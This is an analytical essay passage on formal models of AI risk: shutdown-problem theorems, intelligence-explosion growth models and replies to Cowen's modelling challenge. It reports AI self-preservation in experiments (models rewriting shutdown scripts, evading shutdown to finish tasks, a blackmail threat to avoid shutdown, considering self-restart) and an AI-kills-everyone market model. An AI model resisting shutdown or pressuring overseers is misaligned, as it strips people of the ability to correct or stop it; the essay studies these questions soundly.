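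| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects that the agent likes equally makes no difference to it. |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y. |

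An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to stop people pressing the button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get them to press it if it prefers the opposite. For example, suppose people will press the button with a probability of 50 per cent if the agent leaves it alone and 10 per cent if the agent interferes. An agent that prefers to keep running then has a 90 per cent chance of doing so if it interferes and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility, so it covers more agents than the off-switch game does.

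An agent that had no preference about the button would leave it alone. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the assumption that if an agent prefers neither of two prospects, it likes them exactly equally.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover from zero to five facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent in at most 6, so it has a preference in at least 30.

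The third theorem covers agents that must give something up to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. Under Thornley's conditions, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of those 101. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to influence the button.

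Thornley offers the theorems mainly as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers must make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. He examines each condition and finds no clear way to do this while keeping the agent both useful and safe.

### What a request to shut down would change

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether such theorems support the argument for existential risk. That argument needs a narrower claim than Thornley's, namely that it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that resists a pointless interruption may still stop when people tell it that it is about to kill them.

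Thorstad illustrates this with his dog. The dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but once he asks it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. Thornley's basic situation contains no request, so Thorstad adds an earlier step where people can make one.

A shutdown request can change an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on will produce a benefit worth 10, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause a catastrophe worth −1,000 instead. Carrying on is worth about 9, and shutting down is worth 0. If people would ask the agent to stop in 90 per cent of catastrophic cases and 1 per cent of harmless ones, a request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 8 per cent. Carrying on is now worth about −73, so the agent prefers to shut down.

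This is compatible with Thornley's theorem. An agent that meets the six conditions and now prefers that the button be pressed will try to get it pressed. Thornley counts that as a failure too, since he wants agents to leave the button alone, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

A request to stop can also change what the agent cares about. An agent that values respecting people's wishes may not mind interfering with a button in general, but will mind after someone has asked it to stop. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation after such a request, which is when the condition matters.

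Both replies assume that the agent cares about people. If it cares only about calculating digits of π, a catastrophe for humans is not worth −1,000 to it, and it learns from a request only that someone may soon interrupt the calculation. Thorstad recognises this, and says that defenders of the theorem must argue for such indifference separately. His dog sometimes disobeys, he writes, "but he will not eat me", and the difficulty of making an AI system do everything people want similarly doesn't establish that it would be indifferent to them.

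Thornley had already considered training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Developers could punish the agent whenever it blocked someone's access to the button, until it reliably stopped. But a powerful agent could also build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block access. The training might have taught it to avoid only the methods developers had thought of. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent later found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

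Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. The two philosophers are partly asking for different things. A gap in the training leaves Thornley without the assurance he wants that an agent will allow shutdown, but it is not enough to show that agents are likely to resist when it matters, which is what Thorstad wants evidence of.

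Thornley's preferred solution is to violate Completeness by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained such agents in gridworlds. The agents choose almost at random between a short run and a long one, then collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available. Thorstad objects that choosing this way sacrifices coins. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while an agent that picks evenly between them collects 1.5 on average. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

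### Goals that fit the training

Thornley's theorems take an agent's preferences as given. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which preferences training is likely to produce. They assume a trained agent has learned some reward function that makes its behaviour optimal in every state it visited during training. Many reward functions meet this requirement, because they can assign any rewards to states the agent never visited.

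In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it knows. Suppose the agent is a robot that can shut down or settle permanently in one of three rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shutting down gives a reward once, while a robot that settles in a room receives that room's reward at every step, for a discounted total of ten times the room's reward.

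If the robot has learned a reward of 100 for shutdown and rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for the rooms, it shuts down, because settling in the best room is worth only 60. But if we swap the shutdown reward with any room's reward, settling in that room is worth 1,000 and the robot avoids shutdown. The swaps don't affect the robot's behaviour in training, so all four reward functions fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits, so the chance that it avoids shutdown is three in four among these four functions. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that if there are n states in which a sufficiently patient agent could collect rewards repeatedly, the chance is at least n/(n + 1).

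The true figure can be far higher than this minimum. If the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the robot shuts down in only 1 case in 4,000. If it received the shutdown reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, it would shut down in 1 case in 4. The modeller's choice of how often to reward a switched-off robot therefore changes the shutdown rate by a factor of a thousand.

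Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely, much as he objected to counting relabelled goals. On that assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Thorstad points out that current AI systems learn general features of situations and apply them, though imperfectly, to new ones.

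A version of the theorem holds under a weaker assumption. Suppose training makes each reward function that favours shutdown ten times as likely as any of its swapped counterparts. With n rooms, the chance of avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(n + 10), which is 23 per cent for 3 rooms and 99 per cent for 1,000. However, this still treats every room as a separate opportunity for training to go wrong. A system that had learned a general rule of obeying shutdown requests would apply it however many rooms there were.

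A better defence replaces the counting with the question of which general rule the system has learned. The CoinRun agent generalised the wrong feature of its training. With Thornley's decoy button, an agent might likewise learn "don't block the button" when its developers meant "don't prevent shutdown". Developers also can't rehearse a real catastrophe, so the situations that matter most will differ from those in training. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and supports adding more. He denies that the theorem shows this, and he is right, because the theorem doesn't model how training generalises. The defence supports a warning that agents may resist shutdown in new situations, but not the figure n/(n + 1).

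Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is chosen at random. They describe both assumptions as simplifications, and list them among those they want later work to relax.

### Where the three models part

The off-switch game and Thornley's first theorem describe different situations, so their opposite conclusions don't contradict each other. In the game with a human who is always right, a robot that leaves the switch alone and stays on can be certain that its action is good. If it disables the switch, the probability that its action is good is only 0.6. Interfering with the switch therefore changes what the robot can expect from staying on, which Thornley's basic situation rules out.

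| Model | Does the agent allow shutdown? | Assumption behind the answer | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The off-switch game | Yes, if people are reliable enough | The agent's goal is to benefit people, and their use of the switch is evidence about what benefits them | A press is like a random failure, and the agent acts whenever its plan looks good |
| Thornley's first theorem | No, if it prefers to continue | Interfering has no effect on what follows a press or its absence, and the agent doesn't mind having interfered | An agent that would rather continue may still leave the button alone |
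| Krakovna and Kramar's theorem | Usually not | The agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training | The answer depends on how training generalises |

The models reach opposite conclusions mostly because they treat the agent's attitude to people differently. The off-switch game assumes a favourable attitude, Thornley leaves it open, and Krakovna and Kramar in effect draw it at random. None of the three models can test whether developers will succeed in giving a powerful system the right attitude.

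### Experiments on language models

Experimenters can at least check whether existing systems resist shutdown. In the experiment that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading language models a series of mathematics problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer more problems anyway. The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

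Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the user told it to comply even if this interfered with its current task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the user said the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction".

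The interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter test, in which a model counted as complying only if it immediately ran the shutdown command. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. A request to comply raised this to 84 per cent. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when the team made clear that shutdown took precedence over the problems and that complying meant running the command. It stayed there when the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. When the shutdown came after the models had finished their work, all three complied every time.

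The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to finish an assigned task under ambiguous instructions, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning sometimes described the situation as a possible test, or described getting round the shutdown as the real puzzle.

These results fit Thorstad's account quite well. The original experiment resembled Thornley's basic situation, in which a shutdown is coming and nobody has asked the agent to accept it. Most of the resistance disappeared once someone clearly asked for that acceptance. The exception was Grok 4, which often resisted after a plain request. A real operator in an emergency might not think to add that the request outranks all others.

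In an online discussion of the DeepMind result, one reader objected that finishing the task is the very motive that instrumental convergence predicts. An agent doesn't need a desire to survive if it works out, for each new task, that being switched off would stop it from finishing. The reader expected this reasoning to become stronger as developers train systems for longer tasks, and doubted that developers could forbid every harmful shortcut one at a time. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if people can set a system's goals and limits for each task in plain language. They disagreed about whether such instructions will keep working, and the experiment can't settle that question.

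Thorstad adds that no model in Schlatter and colleagues' study would have caused serious harm by continuing. In another experiment he discusses, which did involve harm, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations if developers do nothing about it, but he does not accept that they will therefore resist when the alternative to shutdown is an existential catastrophe.

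Newer systems still show some resistance to shutdown. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports on an assessment by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that DeepSeek paid to test its model. In 40 per cent of the relevant tests without added safeguards, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down. The tests were scripted, so the figure does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

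A case from ordinary use at OpenAI had a milder outcome. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside process to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment, but said a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

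In most of these cases the system had unfinished work, so it is hard to tell whether it was protecting itself or the task. Migliarini and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates the two better. As *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes it, a model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another, first in the role of the software in use and then in the role of the proposed replacement. The model counts as biased towards self-preservation if it invents drawbacks of switching when it would be replaced and dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement. Even a consistent bias need not come from a goal of surviving. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which reports experiments on a small language model, states that a preference for staying on does not demonstrate a motive.

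Researchers at the University of California found that AI models also act to preserve other AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may have learned this behavior from human writing, in which people protect their families and even strangers. If so, a system could resist shutdown without calculating that it would lose anything, and none of the three formal models of the off switch includes such a cause.

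## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The models of the off switch take a system's abilities as given. Another informal argument depends on how fast those abilities grow. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so better systems speed up the research, which produces still better systems. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". As an argument for existential risk, it has four premises:

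1. AI systems will take over AI research.
2. Each improvement will then make the next one come sooner.
3. People will be unable to keep control of systems that improve so quickly.
4. Losing control of them would be a catastrophe.

Growth models can test the second premise. They assume the first, and they usually contain nothing that could stand for the third or fourth.

### How long each doubling takes

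The basic model has two quantities. S is the level of the software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. R is all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

S = R^r

and that the amount of research per month is proportional to S. In other words, AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good does it twice as fast. The exponent r measures the returns to research: it is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once.

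For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, because the easier discoveries come first. But the software is now twice as good, so the research also goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling, divided by the time for the one before, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is below 1 if r is above 1, and progress then accelerates. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

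| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 years |

With r = 2, the times in years are 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + …, a sum that never exceeds about 3.4. The model therefore predicts infinitely good software within about 3.4 years. Real software can't become infinitely good, so something missing from the model must slow progress before then. With r = 0.8, software keeps improving indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

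### Compute and other limits

The most important omission is compute, the processing power that researchers need to test their ideas. An AI company could have a million AIs doing research and still have to wait for its chips to run their experiments.

Models often include compute by making research effort proportional to labour^a × compute^(1 − a), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If better software increases only the labour, doubling S multiplies research effort by 2^a instead of 2. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/a. If labour and compute are equally important (a = 1/2), even r = 2 only keeps the doubling time constant.

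How much labour matters is disputed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a = 0.55, which implies r must exceed about 1.8. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. That cuts the effective returns to research to about a third and puts them below the threshold for acceleration.

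In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider two such bottlenecks: experiments take a lot of compute, and training an AI system from scratch takes months. They find possible ways around both, partly because algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software that is twice as good also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the useful amount of compute grows with S too, and compute is less of a constraint than the formula suggests. This reply is weaker if some algorithms show their value only in very large experiments, because a company then can't learn what it needs from many small ones.

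The basic model also has no upper limit on how good software can get, and it leaves out feedback through hardware, in which AI helps design better chips or build more of them. Leaving out hardware feedback makes the predicted progress too slow, whereas the model's other omissions make it too fast.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly research effort grew. Eth and Davidson conclude from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and make progress accelerate even without more chips.

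Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked how far the process would go. Their model adds a one-off speed-up when AI first takes over the research, a limit on software, and returns that fall as software approaches that limit. They ran the model many times with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

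The range for r is very wide. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before at the bottom of the range and 0.6 times as long at the top. Spreading the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale gives a 58 per cent chance that r is above 1. So the percentages mostly reflect the modellers' uncertainty about the model's inputs. In an online discussion, one author called the estimates of the limit on software "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

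Past data also come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing quickly. Because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together, it is hard to separate their contributions when estimating r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with half the compute made nearly as much progress, compute would matter less than critics of a software intelligence explosion suppose.

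### The AI 2027 timelines model

The choice of equation can matter more than the data. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The forecast estimated when the horizon would be long enough for AI to replace human programmers.

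In one version of the forecast, the horizon grew exponentially, so every doubling took the same time. In another it grew "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take ten times as long as the first, compared with 3.4 times as long in the basic model with r = 2.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and replacing programmers requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The table shows how long it takes to reach that horizon from two very different starting points.

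| Growth of the horizon | Starting from 1 hour | Starting from 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 49 months | 103 months |
| Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time | 31 months | 41 months |

The weaker starting point delays the result by four and a half years on the exponential curve but by only ten months on the superexponential curve, although the system starts out 3,600 times worse. On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts, so the result depends mostly on the choice of that curve and much less on what AI can do today.

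titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, made the curve a main target. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, found the arguments for superexponential growth conceptually flawed. The alternative that the forecasters labelled exponential was not exponential either, because their code also sped progress up as AI began to help with research.

The forecasters expected doublings to get easier because a person who can complete a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one may require some. A system with all the relevant skills might manage tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. This is a reason to expect some acceleration at some point, but it doesn't imply that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, or that the acceleration has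 already begun.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, largely accepts the criticism of the curve. Its author had tried out the forecasters' code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, but still saw a use for imperfect models. This is a fair defence of publishing the code, because anyone could change the assumption and see how the forecast changed, which nobody can do with a forecast based on intuition.

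The forecasters later replaced the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the disagreement over superexponential growth a "huge" weakness of relying on time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Coding uplift is easier to connect to the milestone they care about, but extrapolating it still requires assuming a growth curve.

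Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In November 2026 they and their colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that an AI company will probably be able to do without human researchers in 2027, unless it deliberately slows down.

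They changed their minds because of an estimate that AI had sped up progress at one company by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 per cent in their model, even with their most aggressive assumptions. They responded by keeping only the model runs that matched the new estimate. The median date in these runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations of the recent evidence gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The data had narrowed the disagreement, but the date still varied by more than a year depending on the method.

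### What METR measured

The new estimate came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

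The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

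These figures are good evidence that progress became faster. They say much less about r. Suppose that software had been doubling every 12 months, and that AI then takes over the research and cuts the next doubling to 6 months. From there, the basic model predicts the following:

- With r = 2, the doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and software improves by 2.5 doublings in the first year.
- With r = 0.8, they take 6, 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months, and software improves by 1.9 doublings in the first year.

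The old rate was one doubling a year, so an observer would measure a speed-up of 2.5 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Both are inside METR's confidence interval. With r = 2 the model explodes within 21 months, while with r = 0.8 the doubling time returns to 12 months in less than three years. An observer can't tell the two cases apart from a single year of faster progress, because the outcome depends on whether the speed-up itself grows or fades.

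Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the loop into steps. Better AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the prediction by some economists that a fixed supply of compute would block any speed-up from extra labour, since such a speed-up has occurred. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the objection. Overall, he concludes that it "could go either way".

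Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is more alarmed. She argues that AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because labour is only one input to progress. She estimates that algorithmic improvement would have to be two to three times faster to double overall progress. If compute for experiments is as important as labour, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she puts the required increase at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

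Cotra's calculation supports two opposite conclusions. A tenfold increase in labour is enormous, and if labour continues to grow, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the calculation also implies that the tenfold increase only doubled progress, which a critic could take as a sign of how strongly compute and diminishing returns limit the loop.

Tadepalli questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In the model with a = 0.55, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 per cent. On this reasoning, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers from the incentive that Anthropic expanded its compute in this way. If it did not, METR's higher figure could be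 right.

### Time horizons

METR also measured the time horizons that *AI 2027* relied on, and found in March 2025 that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster, and in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

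Faster growth in the horizon does not show that r is above 1, because the horizon is not the S of the model. Horizons could grow faster because AI companies spent more on chips and staff. They could also grow faster while software improved at a constant rate, if long tasks turn out to need few new skills, as *AI 2027* argued. The set of tasks could also have changed. METR (2026) reported in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

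The horizon also mainly covers tasks with checkable answers, but research includes other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If the judgement needed for such work improves more slowly than coding, it could become the bottleneck. The basic model can't represent this because it describes all abilities with a single number.

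### From fast progress to catastrophe

If someone settled all of this and showed that r is 1.5, progress would accelerate until it approached some limit, and the second premise would be true. The third and fourth would remain untested, because the basic model has no people who oversee the systems, no restrictions that could fail and no outcome that stands for extinction or loss of control. The model is therefore uninformative about the argument as a whole under the conditions that Kovarik and colleagues set out.

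A modeller could add a second curve for people's ability to check and correct AI systems. If AI also speeds up safety research, this ability might grow as fast as S, and no gap would open even with r = 2. If it grows more slowly, a gap opens even without acceleration. For example, if software doubles every 12 months and oversight every 18, software will have improved about a thousandfold after ten years and oversight only about a hundredfold. The value of r doesn't determine which of these happens, and nobody has a good measure of oversight to put into the second curve. Even a large gap would not show that a catastrophe follows, because that depends on what the systems try to do. (Economists have built growth models that include a risk of catastrophe and weigh it against the benefits of growth.)

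Acceleration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument's conclusion. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop does not accelerate, and he thinks society could not handle that pace either.

METR treats speed and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Lifland and colleagues also need a premise beyond speed to support their call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. They say that companies are not on track to align an AI system that can replace their researchers, meaning to give it goals that people would endorse.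 Their timelines model predicts when such a system will arrive but has no variable for its goals.

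## Economic models and the demand for a mathematical model of the risk

Growth models of AI research predict how capable the software becomes, but not what happens to people afterwards. In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on *EconTalk*, an economics podcast, that nobody had modelled that part. He had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of "how the world is supposed to end", but as far as he could tell, "there isn't a single model done" after about twenty years of serious discussion. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces his remarks.

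Cowen compared AI with COVID-19 and climate change, where he said people can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and see how they do against data. He didn't want to dismiss the worry about AI, and invited those who held it to publish their models so that others could discuss the assumptions. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reposted the episode's blunter description, according to which the worriers "need to make a more convincing case".

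He was asking for both visible assumptions and a test against data. Any model can provide the first, but the second is much harder to supply here because nobody has a record of past extinctions caused by AI.

### Replies to the challenge

Some readers answered that models already existed. They cited a 2022 report by Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps, and a larger model of a similar kind built in the software Analytica. The off-switch game and the first power-seeking theorems were also several years old by then. So Cowen's claim was false if a model of any part of the argument counts.

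One reader guessed that Cowen wanted something narrower, a model in which an economist describes what AI companies, AI systems, regulators and thieves each want and can do, and then checks whether a catastrophe follows. Carlsmith's report doesn't do this, because its probabilities are judgements. On this reading Cowen had a point, since the step from "the AI is misaligned" to "a catastrophe happens" most needed a model.

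Others saw no need for a mathematical model. An AI safety researcher who later took up the challenge described the usual reasons, which he had at first shared: the conceptual case is simple enough without mathematics, a modeller has enough free parameters to get any answer, and Cowen didn't seem open to persuasion. The first reason is weak. Biologists also thought the argument that staying near relatives favours altruism was simple, until Taylor's model showed what they had left out. The complaint about free parameters is stronger, as the *AI 2027* forecasts illustrate, but even a model that can give any answer may help people find which parameter they disagree about.

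A more hostile reply called any mathematical model at this stage "pretense of knowledge". On this view, formulas would only make guesses look scientific, because nobody knows which technical path leads to advanced AI or what goals such a system would have.

Other replies concerned politics and strategy. People estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan by running war games and asking experts. No equation predicts whether a particular government will build a nuclear bomb, although physicists can model fission. The COVID-19 models that Cowen mentioned had a mathematical part that tracked infections and a sociological part about how the public would respond, and much of the sociological part turned out to be wrong. An argument about AI might similarly need models for its technical steps and expert judgement for the rest. However, economists do model strategic choices, so a step is not beyond mathematics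 just because it involves decisions.

One reader asked what a model would have looked like ten million years ago if someone had claimed that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate, so anyone making the case would have had to tell speculative stories about weapons. The example is a good answer to people who treat the lack of a model as evidence of safety, but it is not evidence that the stories about AI are true, because one could have told equally speculative stories about many animals that never threatened anyone.

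In the most practical reply, a reader offered $300 for a model of self-improvement and suggested checking whether it implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. The reader compared two loops. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, can also optimise itself, but repeating this never makes it enormously better. Both loops involve self-improvement, so a model that predicts an explosion from self-improvement alone would wrongly predict one for the compiler. The feedback model of AI research avoids this mistake only by assuming that AI does all of the research, which was plainly false in 1982.

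On the prediction site Manifold, people could bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an "actual mathematical model" of the risk. The outcome depended on Cowen's opinion, which might not reflect the quality of any model. The following year, the AI safety researcher who took up the challenge wrote that his field had basically ignored it.

### Two models offered in response

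That researcher's model, posted online in 2024, starts from a standard account of a market. There are n consumers and m goods. Each consumer begins with some of every good and trades at market prices to get the bundle they like best, and more of any good is always better. One consumer is a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it can kill everyone else and take their goods (k = 1) or leave them alone (k = 0). Its budget is

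(1 − k) × (value of its own goods) + k × (value of everyone's goods)

The theorem is that an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. This is because killing gives the AI a larger budget at any prices, so it can afford everything it could before and more.

Suppose the AI has 8 units of metal and 2 of energy, while humanity has 2 of metal and 8 of energy. Both value a bundle at the square root of the product of its metal and energy. Without trade, the AI's bundle is worth √16 = 4. With trade, each side ends up with 5 units of each good, a bundle worth 5. If the AI kills everyone, it has 10 units of each good, a bundle worth 10.

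This calculation assumes that killing uses up no resources and always works, and the model has no variable for the chance of success or for goods destroyed in the fighting. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would attack only if its chance of success were above one half. Similarly, if the fighting destroyed goods, the AI would gain only if more than half of them survived.

The model's author wrote that adding the option to kill felt almost like cheating. He wanted a baseline that would force sceptics to say where they disagree, and he listed three possible objections: AI will be unable to kill everyone, developers will give it a goal that rules this out, or real systems don't maximise a utility function. The model assumes the opposite of each, so it can't test them. It takes as given the extinction argument's premises that the AI's goal is wrong and that restrictions fail, and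 derives only that such an agent would use its opportunity to kill everyone.

The 1982 check exposes a further problem, which is that nothing in the equations is specific to AI. If a king had the same option, the model would predict that he kills all his subjects. Feudal lords mostly took tribute from their serfs and left them alive, because the serfs grew food. In the model nobody produces anything, so people's only value to the AI is what they already own. One reader of the post asked for a version with production, in which the AI might do better by keeping people alive.

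The other model is a small computer simulation in which alignment rises at first, then falls rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. Its author considered it too simple to be strong evidence and reported in the discussion of Cowen's challenge that Cowen had agreed it was cool but "not actual evidence".

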